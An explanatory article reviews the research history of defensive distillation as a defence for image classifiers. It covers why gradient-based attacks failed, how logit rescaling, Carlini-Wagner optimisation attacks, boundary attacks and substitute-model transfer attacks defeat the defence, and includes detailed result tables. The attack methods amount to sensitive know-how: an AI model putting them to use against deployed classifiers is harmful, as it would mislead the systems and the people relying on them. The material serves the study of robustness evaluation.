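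| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 2 | 82.23% | 87.67% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 30 | 1.44% | 13.23% |
| T = 40 | 0.45% | 9.34% |
| T = 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 100 the attack reached about 4 of the 900 MNIST targets, down from 863. On CIFAR-10 it reached 46, down from 791. Above T = 20, the MNIST count rose and fell by fewer than ten targets, which probably means nothing.

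Some of the attack success rates that Papernot and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 disagree slightly. For the undefended network, they give 87.89% in the table of results by temperature, 89.9% in the text on the T = 20 experiment and 92.78% in the description of the attack's set-up. For the distilled network at T = 20, they give 18.23% in the table and 16.76% in the text. These differences are too small to affect the overall result.

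Distillation at T = 1 did very little on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded slightly more often than without distillation. Copying one network into another is evidently not enough, and the protection depends on the temperature. This could be because hotter soft labels carry more information, as the researchers believed, or because training at a high temperature and then switching to T = 1 has some effect of its own. Training a network on hard labels at T = 100 and using it at T = 1, without a second network, would have helped to separate these explanations, but the published comparisons don't include this control.

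To explain why the gains level off, Papernot and colleagues measured the highest probability that the CIFAR-10 network gave to any class. It averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. With ten classes it can't go below 0.1, so raising T further hardly changes the probabilities.

Distillation had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, the distilled MNIST network classified 99.05% of clean images correctly, about half a percentage point less than before distillation, and the CIFAR-10 network improved slightly to 81.39%. Across all temperatures, accuracy fell by less than 1.28 points on MNIST and changed by at most 1.37 points on CIFAR-10.

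### Gradients, distances and confidence

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients that the attack relies on, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, 4,763 images had gradients with an average size above 0.001. After distillation at T = 100, only 172 did, and the number of images with an average below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 to 7,908. The researchers summarised this as a reduction in gradient size by factors of more than 10³⁰.

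They took the result as confirmation that distillation smooths the network, but the reduction is far larger than their theory predicts. With fixed logits and a high temperature, the Jacobian shrinks roughly in proportion to T, so raising T to 100 should shrink it by a factor of around 100, or perhaps a few hundred. Something else must account for nearly all of the observed factor of 10³⁰. A tiny gradient also doesn't show how far an input is from the nearest one the network would misclassify.

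To measure that distance, they counted the features the attack had to change to reach the easiest of the nine targets for each test image, then averaged over the test set. A feature is a pixel in MNIST and a single colour value in CIFAR-10. On MNIST the average rose from 1.55% of the features to 13.79% at T = 20, or from about 12 pixels to 108. In their summary of results, they give the higher figure as 14.08%, without naming a temperature. On CIFAR-10 the average rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50.

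The enormous apparent gain in robustness on MNIST is questionable because the figure is so close to 14.29%, the limit at which the attack stops. Most searches on the distilled network probably reached this limit, in which case the average largely reflects where the researchers set it. JSMA could also have missed adversarial examples for the distilled network that were much closer to the original images.

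The confidence measurements fit badly with the argument that soft labels prevent overconfidence. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Papernot and colleagues recorded the network's confidence if its answer was right and zero if it was wrong. The average rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20, which they reported as a benefit. Since the T = 20 network was right on 81.39% of the images, its average confidence in its correct answers must have been about 99.6%.

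### Label smoothing and the fast gradient sign method

Label smoothing also makes labels less extreme than hard ones, and it needs no first network, but it protected Papernot and colleagues' MNIST network far less than distillation did. The trainer replaces the 1 for the correct class with 0.9 and each 0 with a small constant, which is 0.01 when there are ten classes. JSMA succeeded against the smoothed network 86% of the time, compared with a reported rate below 1% for the distilled network. Papernot and colleagues attributed the difference to the information in the labels, since smoothing treats all the wrong digits alike, while distillation's soft labels record that a particular 7 resembles a 1.

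The experiment shows that slightly softer targets are not enough to stop JSMA. But it is weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation, because they don't mention raising the temperature for the smoothed network. If that network was trained at T = 1, it should be compared with distillation at T = 1, where the attack succeeded 91% of the time even with the first network's probabilities available as labels.

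David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow had separately found that label smoothing gives partial protection against the fast gradient sign method. Papernot and colleagues suggested that smoothing might stop one-step attacks that take little compute, but not more powerful multi-step ones. They left testing defensive distillation against other attacks to future work, but thought the defence would probably help there too.

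In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel tested defensive distillation against the fast gradient sign method, using the same MNIST architecture and all 10,000 test images. With pixel changes of 0.3, the attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on the undefended network. On the distilled networks, its success rate fell as the temperature rose, to below 1.5% at T = 100. The defence had now stopped two different attacks, but both use the network's gradients to choose their changes, so they could fail for the same reason.

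Papernot and colleagues wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers". They argued that existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any model, and that it was not clear how an attacker who knew about the distillation could use that knowledge.

JSMA was a poor basis for this confidence. In the paper that introduced it, Papernot and colleagues described it as a heuristic search without backtracking. Once it has brightened a pixel, it never reverses the change, even if starting differently would have required fewer changes. None of these experiments included an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

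## July 2016: why known attacks failed and how rescaling restored them

In July 2016, two months after the symposium presentation, Carlini and Wagner released a short note showing that a small change to JSMA defeated defensive distillation. They rebuilt the defence on MNIST with the same nine-layer architecture and a slightly smaller learning rate. Their undistilled and distilled networks classified 99.4% and 99.1% of clean images correctly. They chose a distillation temperature of T = 100, at which the original JSMA had almost always failed.

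### Why the logits grow

During training, the softmax divides every logit by T. The network lowers its loss on a clear image by giving a confident answer, and it can only do that if its logits are large enough to survive the division. Suppose an ordinary network would learn the logits u for some image. A network trained at temperature T gets the same probabilities, and therefore the same loss, from logits T times as large:

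$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Tu}{T}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}(u).$$

To check that this happens in practice, Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of each image's logits (the L1 norm). The average was 5.8 for the undistilled network and 482 for the one distilled at T = 100, which is 83 times as large. The growth isn't always so close to T. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), Katzir and Elovici distilled a network at T = 30 to distinguish just two MNIST digits, and its logits were roughly 15 times larger.

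Logit growth undermines the argument that a high temperature shrinks the Jacobian. If the logits become T times larger, they also change T times as fast with each pixel, which cancels the factor 1/T in the formula for the Jacobian. At its training temperature, a distilled network can therefore be exactly as sensitive as an ordinary one.

### Why the gradient rounds to zero

When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, the large logits go into the softmax undivided. If an ordinary network gives an image logits of 4 for the correct class, 0 for the runner-up and −1 for a third class, distillation at T = 100 turns these into 400, 0 and −100. At T = 1 the runner-up's probability is then about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Neural networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, the smallest positive one being about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero.

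The gradient disappears with it. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the softmax input for class i is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = q_i - y_i,$$

where q_i is the network's probability for the class and y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Backpropagation multiplies these numbers by the slopes of the earlier layers to get the gradient for each pixel. If they are all zero, every pixel's gradient is zero too.

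| Network | Softmax inputs | Probabilities | Gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistilled | 4, 0, −1 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | −0.024, 0.018, 0.007 |
| Distilled at T = 100, run at T = 1 | 400, 0, −100 | 1, 10⁻¹⁷⁴, 10⁻²¹⁷ | 0, 0, 0 |
| Distilled, logits divided by 100 | 4, 0, −1 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | −0.024, 0.018, 0.007 |

This can happen without high confidence during training. A probability rounds to zero once its logit is about 104 below the highest one. Training at T = 100 divides that gap to about 1.04, which makes the top class less than three times as likely as the other one.

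Part of the gradient is lost earlier, when the logit gap reaches about 17. The correct class's probability then rounds to exactly 1, so its entry in the gradient becomes zero while the other entries are still tiny positive numbers. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) identifies underflow and rounding errors as a fundamental reason why attacks based on cross-entropy fail on both distilled and other models.

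Softmax saturation also explains two odd results in the original evaluation. The first is that gradients shrank by factors of more than 10³⁰, far more than Papernot and colleagues' theory predicted. Probabilities fall exponentially as the logit gap grows, so a gap of 100 shrinks a probability by a factor of about 10⁴³. The second is that the distilled CIFAR-10 network was about 99.6% confident in its correct answers, although soft labels were supposed to prevent overconfidence. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, saw the same overconfidence in networks they distilled at T = 50, where the probabilities of the unchosen classes vanished "despite distillation's stated purpose of discouraging certainty".

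### Rescaling doesn't change the answer

An attacker who knows the parameters can undo the saturation by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. Like any change of temperature, this alters the probabilities but never the predicted class. The attacker can therefore search for an adversarial example on a rescaled copy of the network and use it unchanged against the original.

Conversely, multiplying an undefended network's logits by 100 would make its gradients vanish without changing the distance to any adversarial example. Croce and Hein (2019) make this point about classifiers in general in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Their attack uses differences between logits, and they prove that multiplying the logits by any positive number doesn't change its output.

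Distillation could still affect robustness, because it also trains a new set of weights, which could move the decision boundary. But the larger logits would not be the cause of that shift, and the low attack success rates would not be evidence of it.

Katzir and Elovici ran a control experiment that was missing from the original evaluation. They trained a single network at a high temperature on ordinary hard labels, then set its temperature to 1. They report that on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 this network was about as accurate and as resistant to attack as a fully distilled one, though they give no figures. This suggests that the protection came from lowering the temperature after training, and that the information in the soft labels, which Papernot and colleagues had credited, contributed little.

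Rescaling has since exposed the same weakness in other defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. Dividing the model's logits by a constant made the attack much more effective. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a similar "logit scaling attack" on a defence that gives some training images more weight than others.

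### Why both versions of JSMA failed

Carlini and Wagner call the version of JSMA that uses probabilities JSMA-F and the version that uses logits JSMA-Z. Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA-F against their distilled networks, where it fails because of saturation. The slope of a class's probability is proportional to the probability itself, so when the target's probability rounds to zero, its slope does too. The attack then has no basis for choosing one pixel over another.

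JSMA-Z doesn't have this problem, because it uses the logits, which are computed before the softmax, and their slopes don't vanish. It fails because it treats equal changes in any logit as equally important. Suppose the logits are 10 for the correct class, 0 for the target and −100 for a third class. Raising the third logit to −90 leaves that class's probability close to zero, but lowering the correct class's logit by the same amount, to 0, would turn near certainty into a tie with the target.

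JSMA-Z can therefore reject useful pixels. For example, brightening a pixel might raise the target's logit by 10, lower the correct class's by 5 and raise the third class's by 15. This narrows the gap between the target and the correct class by 15. But the attack requires the combined logits of the other classes to fall, and here they rise by 10, so the pixel scores zero.

Carlini and Wagner say that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits T times larger, but that can't be the whole explanation. If every logit grew by the same factor, every pixel's score would be multiplied by T², the ranking of the pixels would stay the same, and JSMA-Z would work as well as before. Training at a high temperature must also change the logits relative to one another, for example by making those of very unlikely classes vary more from image to image. Carlini and Wagner did not measure this.

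### The modified attack

Carlini and Wagner made three changes to JSMA:

1. They computed the scores from probabilities, after dividing the logits by T.
2. They scored pixels by the difference α − β instead of the product of α and |β|.
3. They changed one pixel at a time instead of a pair.

If q̂ stands for the probabilities after the division and t for the target class, the attack changes the pixel p with the highest value of

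$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat q_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_{j} \frac{\partial \hat q_j}{\partial x_p}.$$

Because β equals −α for probabilities, this formula picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. The old product rule would nearly always pick the same pixel, which fits Carlini and Wagner's report that the new score was only slightly better. Changing single pixels instead of pairs mainly saves time, since each round has only 784 candidates to score. Most of the improvement must therefore come from dividing by T.

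With the original limit of 112 changed pixels, the modified attack made the network distilled at T = 100 output the attacker's chosen class on 96.4% of images. It changed 36.4 pixels on average, a little under 5% of the image. Carlini and Wagner also confirmed that the attack worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100.

Against an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded on only 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average. The defended network therefore looks easier to fool, but Carlini and Wagner call the comparison "not an entirely fair" one, because they had modified the attack specifically to beat distilled networks. They also don't say whether they divided the undistilled network's logits by anything. Dividing them by 100 would have made the probabilities almost equal and changed how the attack ranked the pixels.

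A better comparison uses an attack suited to each network. The original JSMA succeeded in 97.1% of its attempts against an undistilled MNIST network and changed about 32 pixels. The modified version succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled MNIST network and changed about 36 pixels. Different researchers trained the two networks, so the four-pixel difference could easily be noise. At most, distillation made the attacker change slightly more of the image.

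The note covers one dataset and one kind of attack, but that is enough to refute the claim that the defence had made adversarial examples hard to find. Carlini and Wagner stress that stopping a greedy search like JSMA doesn't show that a defence will stop other attacks. They advise anyone whose attack fails on a new defence to find out why. Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defence's inventors, later accepted the diagnosis. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they wrote that distillation "destroys gradients" that JSMA and the fast gradient sign method rely on, an effect known as gradient masking.

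### The fast-gradient-sign puzzle

In their note of 19 July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method, because the attack's success rate was below 1.5% at T = 100. They don't mention rescaling. Saturation would also produce a low success rate, because the method leaves a pixel unchanged where the gradient is zero, so the "attacked" image is often identical to the original. The remaining successes may be mostly ordinary mistakes, since a network with 99% accuracy misclassifies about 1% of images without any attack.

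Ross and Doshi-Velez confirmed this by looking at the altered images. They attacked networks distilled at T = 50 on three datasets: MNIST, notMNIST (letters in different typefaces), and photographs of house numbers. On MNIST and notMNIST, the adversarial examples were usually identical to the originals. On the house numbers, however, the attack did produce images that fooled networks.

In the later version of their longer 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner report that dividing the logits by T, which restored JSMA, does not restore the fast gradient sign method against distillation. This suggests that vanishing gradients were not the only obstacle, but Carlini and Wagner write that they are "unable to explain this phenomenon".

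In the first version of that paper, from August 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared the direction chosen by the fast gradient sign method with random directions. The chosen direction often did ten standard deviations better than the random average on undistilled networks, but only one better on a distilled network. This suggests that the gradient pointed in a poor direction and was not merely too small. However, their formula for the direction uses the undivided logits, so the comparison may not apply to the repaired attack.

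Later work offers a partial explanation, based on the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the targeted version of the fast gradient sign method worked on distilled networks without rescaling, and Katzir and Elovici set out to explain why. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, but on a saturated network the gradient of that loss rounds to zero. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the target class. The network gives that class a probability of nearly 0, while the loss is lowest at 1, so the gradient with respect to the target's logit is about 0 − 1 = −1, which does not round to zero.

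JSMA-F is also a targeted attack, yet distillation stops it. Katzir and Elovici's explanation is that part of its score depends on lowering the correct class's probability, whose gradient has vanished. The target's own probability has a vanishing slope as well. The targeted fast gradient sign method escapes because its loss uses the logarithm of the probability:

$$\nabla \log q_t = \frac{\nabla q_t}{q_t}.$$

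Dividing by the tiny q_t cancels the tiny slope, but only if the software computes the loss directly from the logits. A program that first rounds q_t to zero and then takes its logarithm still loses the gradient. Such differences in software might explain why Carlini and Wagner, who also ran targeted attacks, saw zero gradients where Ross and Doshi-Velez did not.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that defensive distillation is "highly effective against non-targeted attacks". Their own two-class experiment shows why this is too generous. They were surprised that the targeted attack succeeded and the untargeted one failed, because with only two classes the two goals are the same. Let c be the correct class and o the other one. The gradients that the two attacks use are

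$$\nabla_x J(x, c) = -q_o\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_o), \qquad \nabla_x J(x, o) = q_c\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_o).$$

The untargeted attack adds the sign of its gradient to the image, and the targeted attack subtracts the sign of its own. In exact arithmetic, both therefore produce the same image. The untargeted attack failed only because q_o rounded to zero. Dividing the logits by T prevents this rounding, so in the two-class case rescaling must make the untargeted attack as successful as the targeted one.

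The ten-class case that puzzled Carlini and Wagner is still unexplained. In that case, the rescaled untargeted gradient is a weighted mixture that mostly favours the runner-up class, so it should be a reasonable guide. Katzir and Elovici didn't test an attack with divided logits. One possible explanation is that a distilled network's logits curve more sharply, so the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the effect of one large step. An attack that took many small steps and recomputed the gradient each time would then still succeed.

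In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues ran a many-step attack of this kind on a distilled network, using 100 MNIST images. When the attack used the softmax output, the network's robust accuracy was 95%. For ten images, they also removed the limit on how much the attack could change each image, which guarantees that adversarial examples exist, and the attack still found none. When the attack used the logits instead of the softmax, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

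Their result fits the idea that one large step is the problem, but doesn't confirm it, because they didn't try a single step with the repaired gradient. The result also gives little information about how close the adversarial examples are to the original images, because the limit was 0.5 per pixel, which is enough to turn any MNIST image into a uniform grey square that no classifier could read.

Katzir and Elovici concluded much more broadly that no defence can block targeted white-box attacks without destroying the network's ability to learn. They argue that a targeted attack computes the same loss as training on a wrongly labelled image, so a network that gives the attacker no gradient could not be trained either. This may be a good reason not to rely on hiding the gradient, but a defence can leave the gradient intact and still force the attacker to change the image more to get a wrong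 answer. Pintor and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made against the network to its training data. They found nothing wrong with its gradients, and it still classified 48% of the attacked images correctly.

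## August 2016–2017: stronger attacks and attacks transferred from other models

Even after Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA by rescaling the logits, it was still a greedy search, so it could show that distilled networks have adversarial examples but not how close the nearest ones are. In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner released three attacks that search for the smallest change that will fool a network, one each for the L0, L2 and L∞ distances. These let them test whether distillation had moved adversarial examples further away or only made them harder for weaker attacks to find.

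### The search as an optimisation problem

The attacks start from the same smallest-change problem that serves to score a model, but with a chosen target class t and a limit on the pixel values:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The last condition keeps every pixel between black and white. The condition on the class is the difficult one, because C jumps from one answer to another and gives a gradient search no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a smoother function f, which is zero or less only when t has caught up with every other class, and added this to the distance:

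$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The constant c sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the change small.

They compared seven versions of f. The attacks use the best one, with an added parameter κ:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than the target. Suppose the handwritten 2 has logits of 10 for "2", 5 for "3" and 1 for "7". If the target is "7", f starts at 10 − 1 = 9 and falls to zero when the logit for "7" equals the largest of the others. The main attacks set κ to zero, so raising the target's logit beyond that point doesn't reduce f any further.

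The choice of f matters even against an undefended network. On MNIST with random targets, the logit version always succeeded, while the same formula with probabilities in place of logits succeeded 44% of the time. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier attacks, also always succeeded, but its changes were about 25% larger on average than the logit version's.

Carlini and Wagner explain this by following the straight path from an image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rises at a nearly constant rate along the path, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start. An attack on the probability therefore needs a huge c to make progress at first, and c averaged about a million for one such objective. Once the curve steepens, that c makes the distance term negligible, and the search moves quickly towards the target however large the change to the image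 becomes. A logit difference has a much steadier slope, so a single value of c can work for the whole search.

### Why softmax saturation doesn't matter

The function f doesn't use the softmax, so rounding errors in the softmax can't affect the attack. Suppose distillation at T = 100 multiplies every logit by exactly 100. In the example above, f then starts at 900 instead of 9, and its gradient is also 100 times larger. Dividing c by 100 restores the original problem. The attack already tries different values of c, so it can make this adjustment even if the attacker doesn't know the temperature.

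JSMA-Z also used logits, but it added up those of every class except the target. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, point out that f compares the target's logit only with the largest logit among the other classes. Large changes in the logits of very unlikely classes therefore can't mislead the search.

### Keeping pixels valid and choosing c

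To keep pixels valid, the attack searches over an unrestricted number w_i for each pixel and sets

$$\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big) - x_i.$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the new pixel value, ½(tanh(w_i) + 1), always lies between 0 and 1. Clipping each pixel back into range after every step disrupts optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. If the clipping is done inside the objective instead, the slope is zero for any pixel pushed past its limit, so the search has no gradient to bring that pixel back into range.

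The complete L2 attack is

$$\min_{w} \Big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\Big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\Big).$$

The search stays too close to the original image to reach the target if c is too small, and reaches it with an unnecessarily large change if c is too large. In a test on MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but gave worse results. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. When comparing objectives, they tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each.

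Gradient descent can also stop at a solution that is only the best nearby, so the attack restarts from several random points near the image. It finally rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels in an image file. If rounding makes the attack fail, a further search adjusts pixels one at a time.

The other two distances need a workaround, because gradient descent handles them badly:

- The L0 attack runs the L2 attack and estimates how much each pixel's change helped to lower f. It returns the least useful pixel to its original value, bars it from changing again and repeats until the L2 attack fails. JSMA works the other way round, by adding pixels.
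- The L∞ attack can't simply penalise the largest change, because two pixels may then take turns at being the largest while the search makes no progress. It penalises every change above a threshold instead, and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fit under it.

### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100, using the original architectures, and attacked them with all three methods. Every attack succeeded on 100% of images, whether the target was a random wrong class, the easiest or the hardest. These are the mean distances for random targets:

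| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The success rate alone is weak evidence, because an attack counts as successful however large a change it makes. The size of the change is more informative, and the L0 results can be compared fairly directly with the original evaluation of the defence. In that evaluation, JSMA had to change about 12 pixels of an MNIST digit to reach the easiest target before distillation, and 108 afterwards. For the same kind of target, the new L0 attack changed 8.5 pixels before distillation and 10 afterwards. Nearly all of the apparent ninefold gain came from JSMA failing to find closer adversarial examples.

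### The remaining increase in distance

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, where the mean L2 distance rose by 25%, but the CIFAR-10 distances rose by about 80% in both L2 and L∞. The CIFAR-10 distances are still very small. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of an image, changes each value by less than three brightness steps out of 255.

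A larger distance could mean that the adversarial examples really are further away, or that the attack searches less well on a distilled network. An attack that ignores gradients altogether can help to separate these explanations. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which sees only the class that the network answers. It starts from random noise that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original image:

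1. Take a small random step that keeps the same distance from the original.
2. If the network still answers wrongly, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image only if the answer is still wrong, and repeat.

The Boundary Attack is slow, and took about 1.2 million queries per photograph in one test on a large network. But it uses only the network's predicted class, which never changes when the softmax temperature is lowered, so lowering the temperature doesn't protect against it.

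Brendel and colleagues report median squared distances, which exaggerate the differences. Taking square roots and converting to L2 gives a distance on MNIST of about 1.68 without distillation and 1.81 with it, an increase of 8%. On CIFAR-10, the distance rose from about 0.13 to 0.20, or roughly 50%. They call the distances for the two kinds of network "fairly similar", which is again more accurate for MNIST than for CIFAR-10.

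Liu and colleagues found a smaller difference with a white-box attack that limits the change to each colour value. To succeed nearly every time on CIFAR-10, the attack needed a limit of about 9 brightness steps on distilled networks and 7 on an undistilled one.

Results from three different attacks therefore suggest that distillation makes these CIFAR-10 networks slightly harder to fool, and a poor search for adversarial examples is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But all three groups used the same architectures and training settings, so the increase in distance might not appear with other architectures or settings. None of the groups reports how much the distance varies when the same network is retrained.

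Its cause is also unclear. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network overfitted badly, with an accuracy of 98% on its training images and 80% on new ones, and soft labels may have reduced the overfitting. Size can't be the cause, since the two networks have the same architecture. Either way, the benefit to the defender is small, because the attacker only has to make a slightly larger change that is still hard to see.

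### Distance and distillation temperature

The original case for the defence relied heavily on an experiment in which JSMA's success rate fell as the temperature rose. Carlini and Wagner repeated this experiment with networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. Their own implementation of JSMA also failed more often as the temperature rose. With the L2 attack, however, the correlation between temperature and the mean distance to an adversarial example was practically zero (−0.05).

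A higher temperature therefore made adversarial examples harder for JSMA to find, but didn't move them further away. Temperature also probably didn't cause the 25% increase on MNIST. If it had, the distance should have grown between T = 1 and T = 100. Retraining on soft labels or chance differences between training runs could still be responsible. The experiment covered only MNIST, so it can't explain the larger increase on CIFAR-10.

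Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes (the L1 distance) to the Carlini–Wagner objective. The penalty tends to concentrate the change in fewer pixels. They confirmed that the Carlini–Wagner attack breaks distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at every temperature tested, and found that their own attack does too.

### High-confidence examples that transfer

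An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and relying on transfer. Carlini and Wagner argue that any successful defence must prevent such transfer.

An example that barely fools one network may not fool another whose decision boundary is in a slightly different place. To address this, the search continues until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by the parameter κ. At κ = 20, the ordinary network gives the target a probability about 485 million times that of any other class.

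As a baseline, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. Adversarial examples made on one network fooled the other more often as κ rose, and nearly all of them succeeded at κ = 20. They then repeated the test with a distilled second network. The success rate reached about 100% there too, but only at κ = 40.

Doubling κ less than doubles the change to the image, because the attack must also close the initial gap between the logits of the correct class and the target. If that gap is 20, the attack has to shift it by 40 to reach κ = 20 and by 60 to reach κ = 40. Since logits change at a fairly steady rate as the image changes, the second change would be roughly 50% larger. The higher κ shows that transfer to the distilled network was harder, but Carlini and Wagner don't give the sizes of the image changes for this test, so it's unclear how much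 more visible they became.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on an MNIST network distilled at T = 100 and got a lower success rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which peaked at nearly 88%, also at κ = 40. Their own attack reached nearly 99% at κ = 50. They counted only cases where the distilled network gave the attacker's chosen class, which is stricter than counting any wrong answer and may partly explain the lower rate. Raising κ too far reduced the success rate, probably because the search often failed to find an example that met the condition. An attack that takes repeated fast-gradient-sign steps, which has no κ parameter, transferred less than 2% of the time.

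### Substitute models

These transfer tests assume that the attacker has plenty of labelled training data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can do without it. Their attacker knows nothing about the target's architecture, parameters or training data, and sees only the class it assigns to each input. The attack builds a substitute from these answers:

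1. Collect a few images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its answers as labels.
3. Train a substitute network on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by shifting every pixel by 0.1. The direction of the shift is the sign of the substitute's gradient for the class that the target assigned.
5. Add the new images to the collection and return to step 2.

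Each round doubles the collection, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. Step 4 concentrates the queries where the substitute's output changes fastest, which helps the substitute learn the target's decision boundaries. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, their substitutes failed to learn.

The substitute model doesn't have to be accurate. Papernot and colleagues attacked an undefended digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a commercial service. One substitute classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, yet MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made using it, with pixel changes of 0.3. The substitute can also be a different type of model from the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) report in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that both neural networks and logistic regression can substitute for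 every type of classifier they studied except decision trees.

Papernot and colleagues partially explain this transfer. The fast gradient sign method produces the same adversarial example for two networks if their gradients have the same signs. Using a statistical test, they found that the gradient signs of their substitutes and the target were strongly correlated. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digits are.

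To test distillation, the researchers trained their own MNIST target networks at T = 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to these networks, but the examples it produced on a substitute network fooled them at every temperature. The researchers plot these results as curves and give no percentages. Katzir and Elovici's summary says that the distilled network misclassified most of the examples.

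The substitute works because it learns from the distilled network's answers, which distillation leaves intact, and so roughly copies that network. But the substitute is an ordinary network trained at T = 1, so its softmax doesn't saturate in the same way and the attacker can use its gradients.

This result also narrows down why the fast gradient sign method fails on distilled networks even after rescaling. Examples from the substitute fool the distilled network with a single large step, so the distilled network's own gradient must often point in a less useful direction.

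Transfer from a substitute doesn't defeat every defence. Papernot and colleagues also trained MNIST networks on fast-gradient-sign examples and then attacked them with pixel changes of 0.3:

| Size of changes used in training | Direct attack succeeds | Attack through a substitute succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |

Training on the smaller changes left the network much more exposed to attacks transferred from the substitute model than to direct attacks, as distillation did. Training on the larger changes stopped both kinds of attack. This is limited evidence of robustness, because every attack here took only one step. But it shows that the substitute attack can fail, which makes its success against distillation more meaningful. By 2017, Papernot and McDaniel accepted that both substitute models and optimisation attacks could evade their defence.

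### Attacks that use the output probabilities

Many online services return probabilities as well as an answer. In principle, these are enough to run the Carlini–Wagner attack without seeing any logits. Liu and colleagues show why. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every class, and this term cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

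$$\log q_i - \log q_j = z_i - z_j$$

In a distilled network, however, most of the probabilities round to zero, which has no finite logarithm, so saturation is again a problem.

Liu and colleagues tried to get around this by adding a small constant to each probability and adding random noise to the image at every step of the search. Against a network distilled at T = 5, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time without the noise and over 85% with it. At T = 100 the attack still mostly failed, though the paper reports its success rate as 26.6% in the results table but about 35% in the text.

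They call this the first black-box attack on distilled networks, overlooking the earlier substitute attack. It's also doubtful that the method is fully black-box, because the optimiser needs gradients and the description doesn't explain how an attacker who sees only probabilities would obtain them.

Their more useful experiment tested examples made on a network distilled at one temperature against networks distilled at others:

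| Examples made at | Success at T = 5 | Success at T = 20 | Success at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 86.6% | 84.4% | 78.8% |
| T = 20 | 46.6% | 55.5% | 46.6% |
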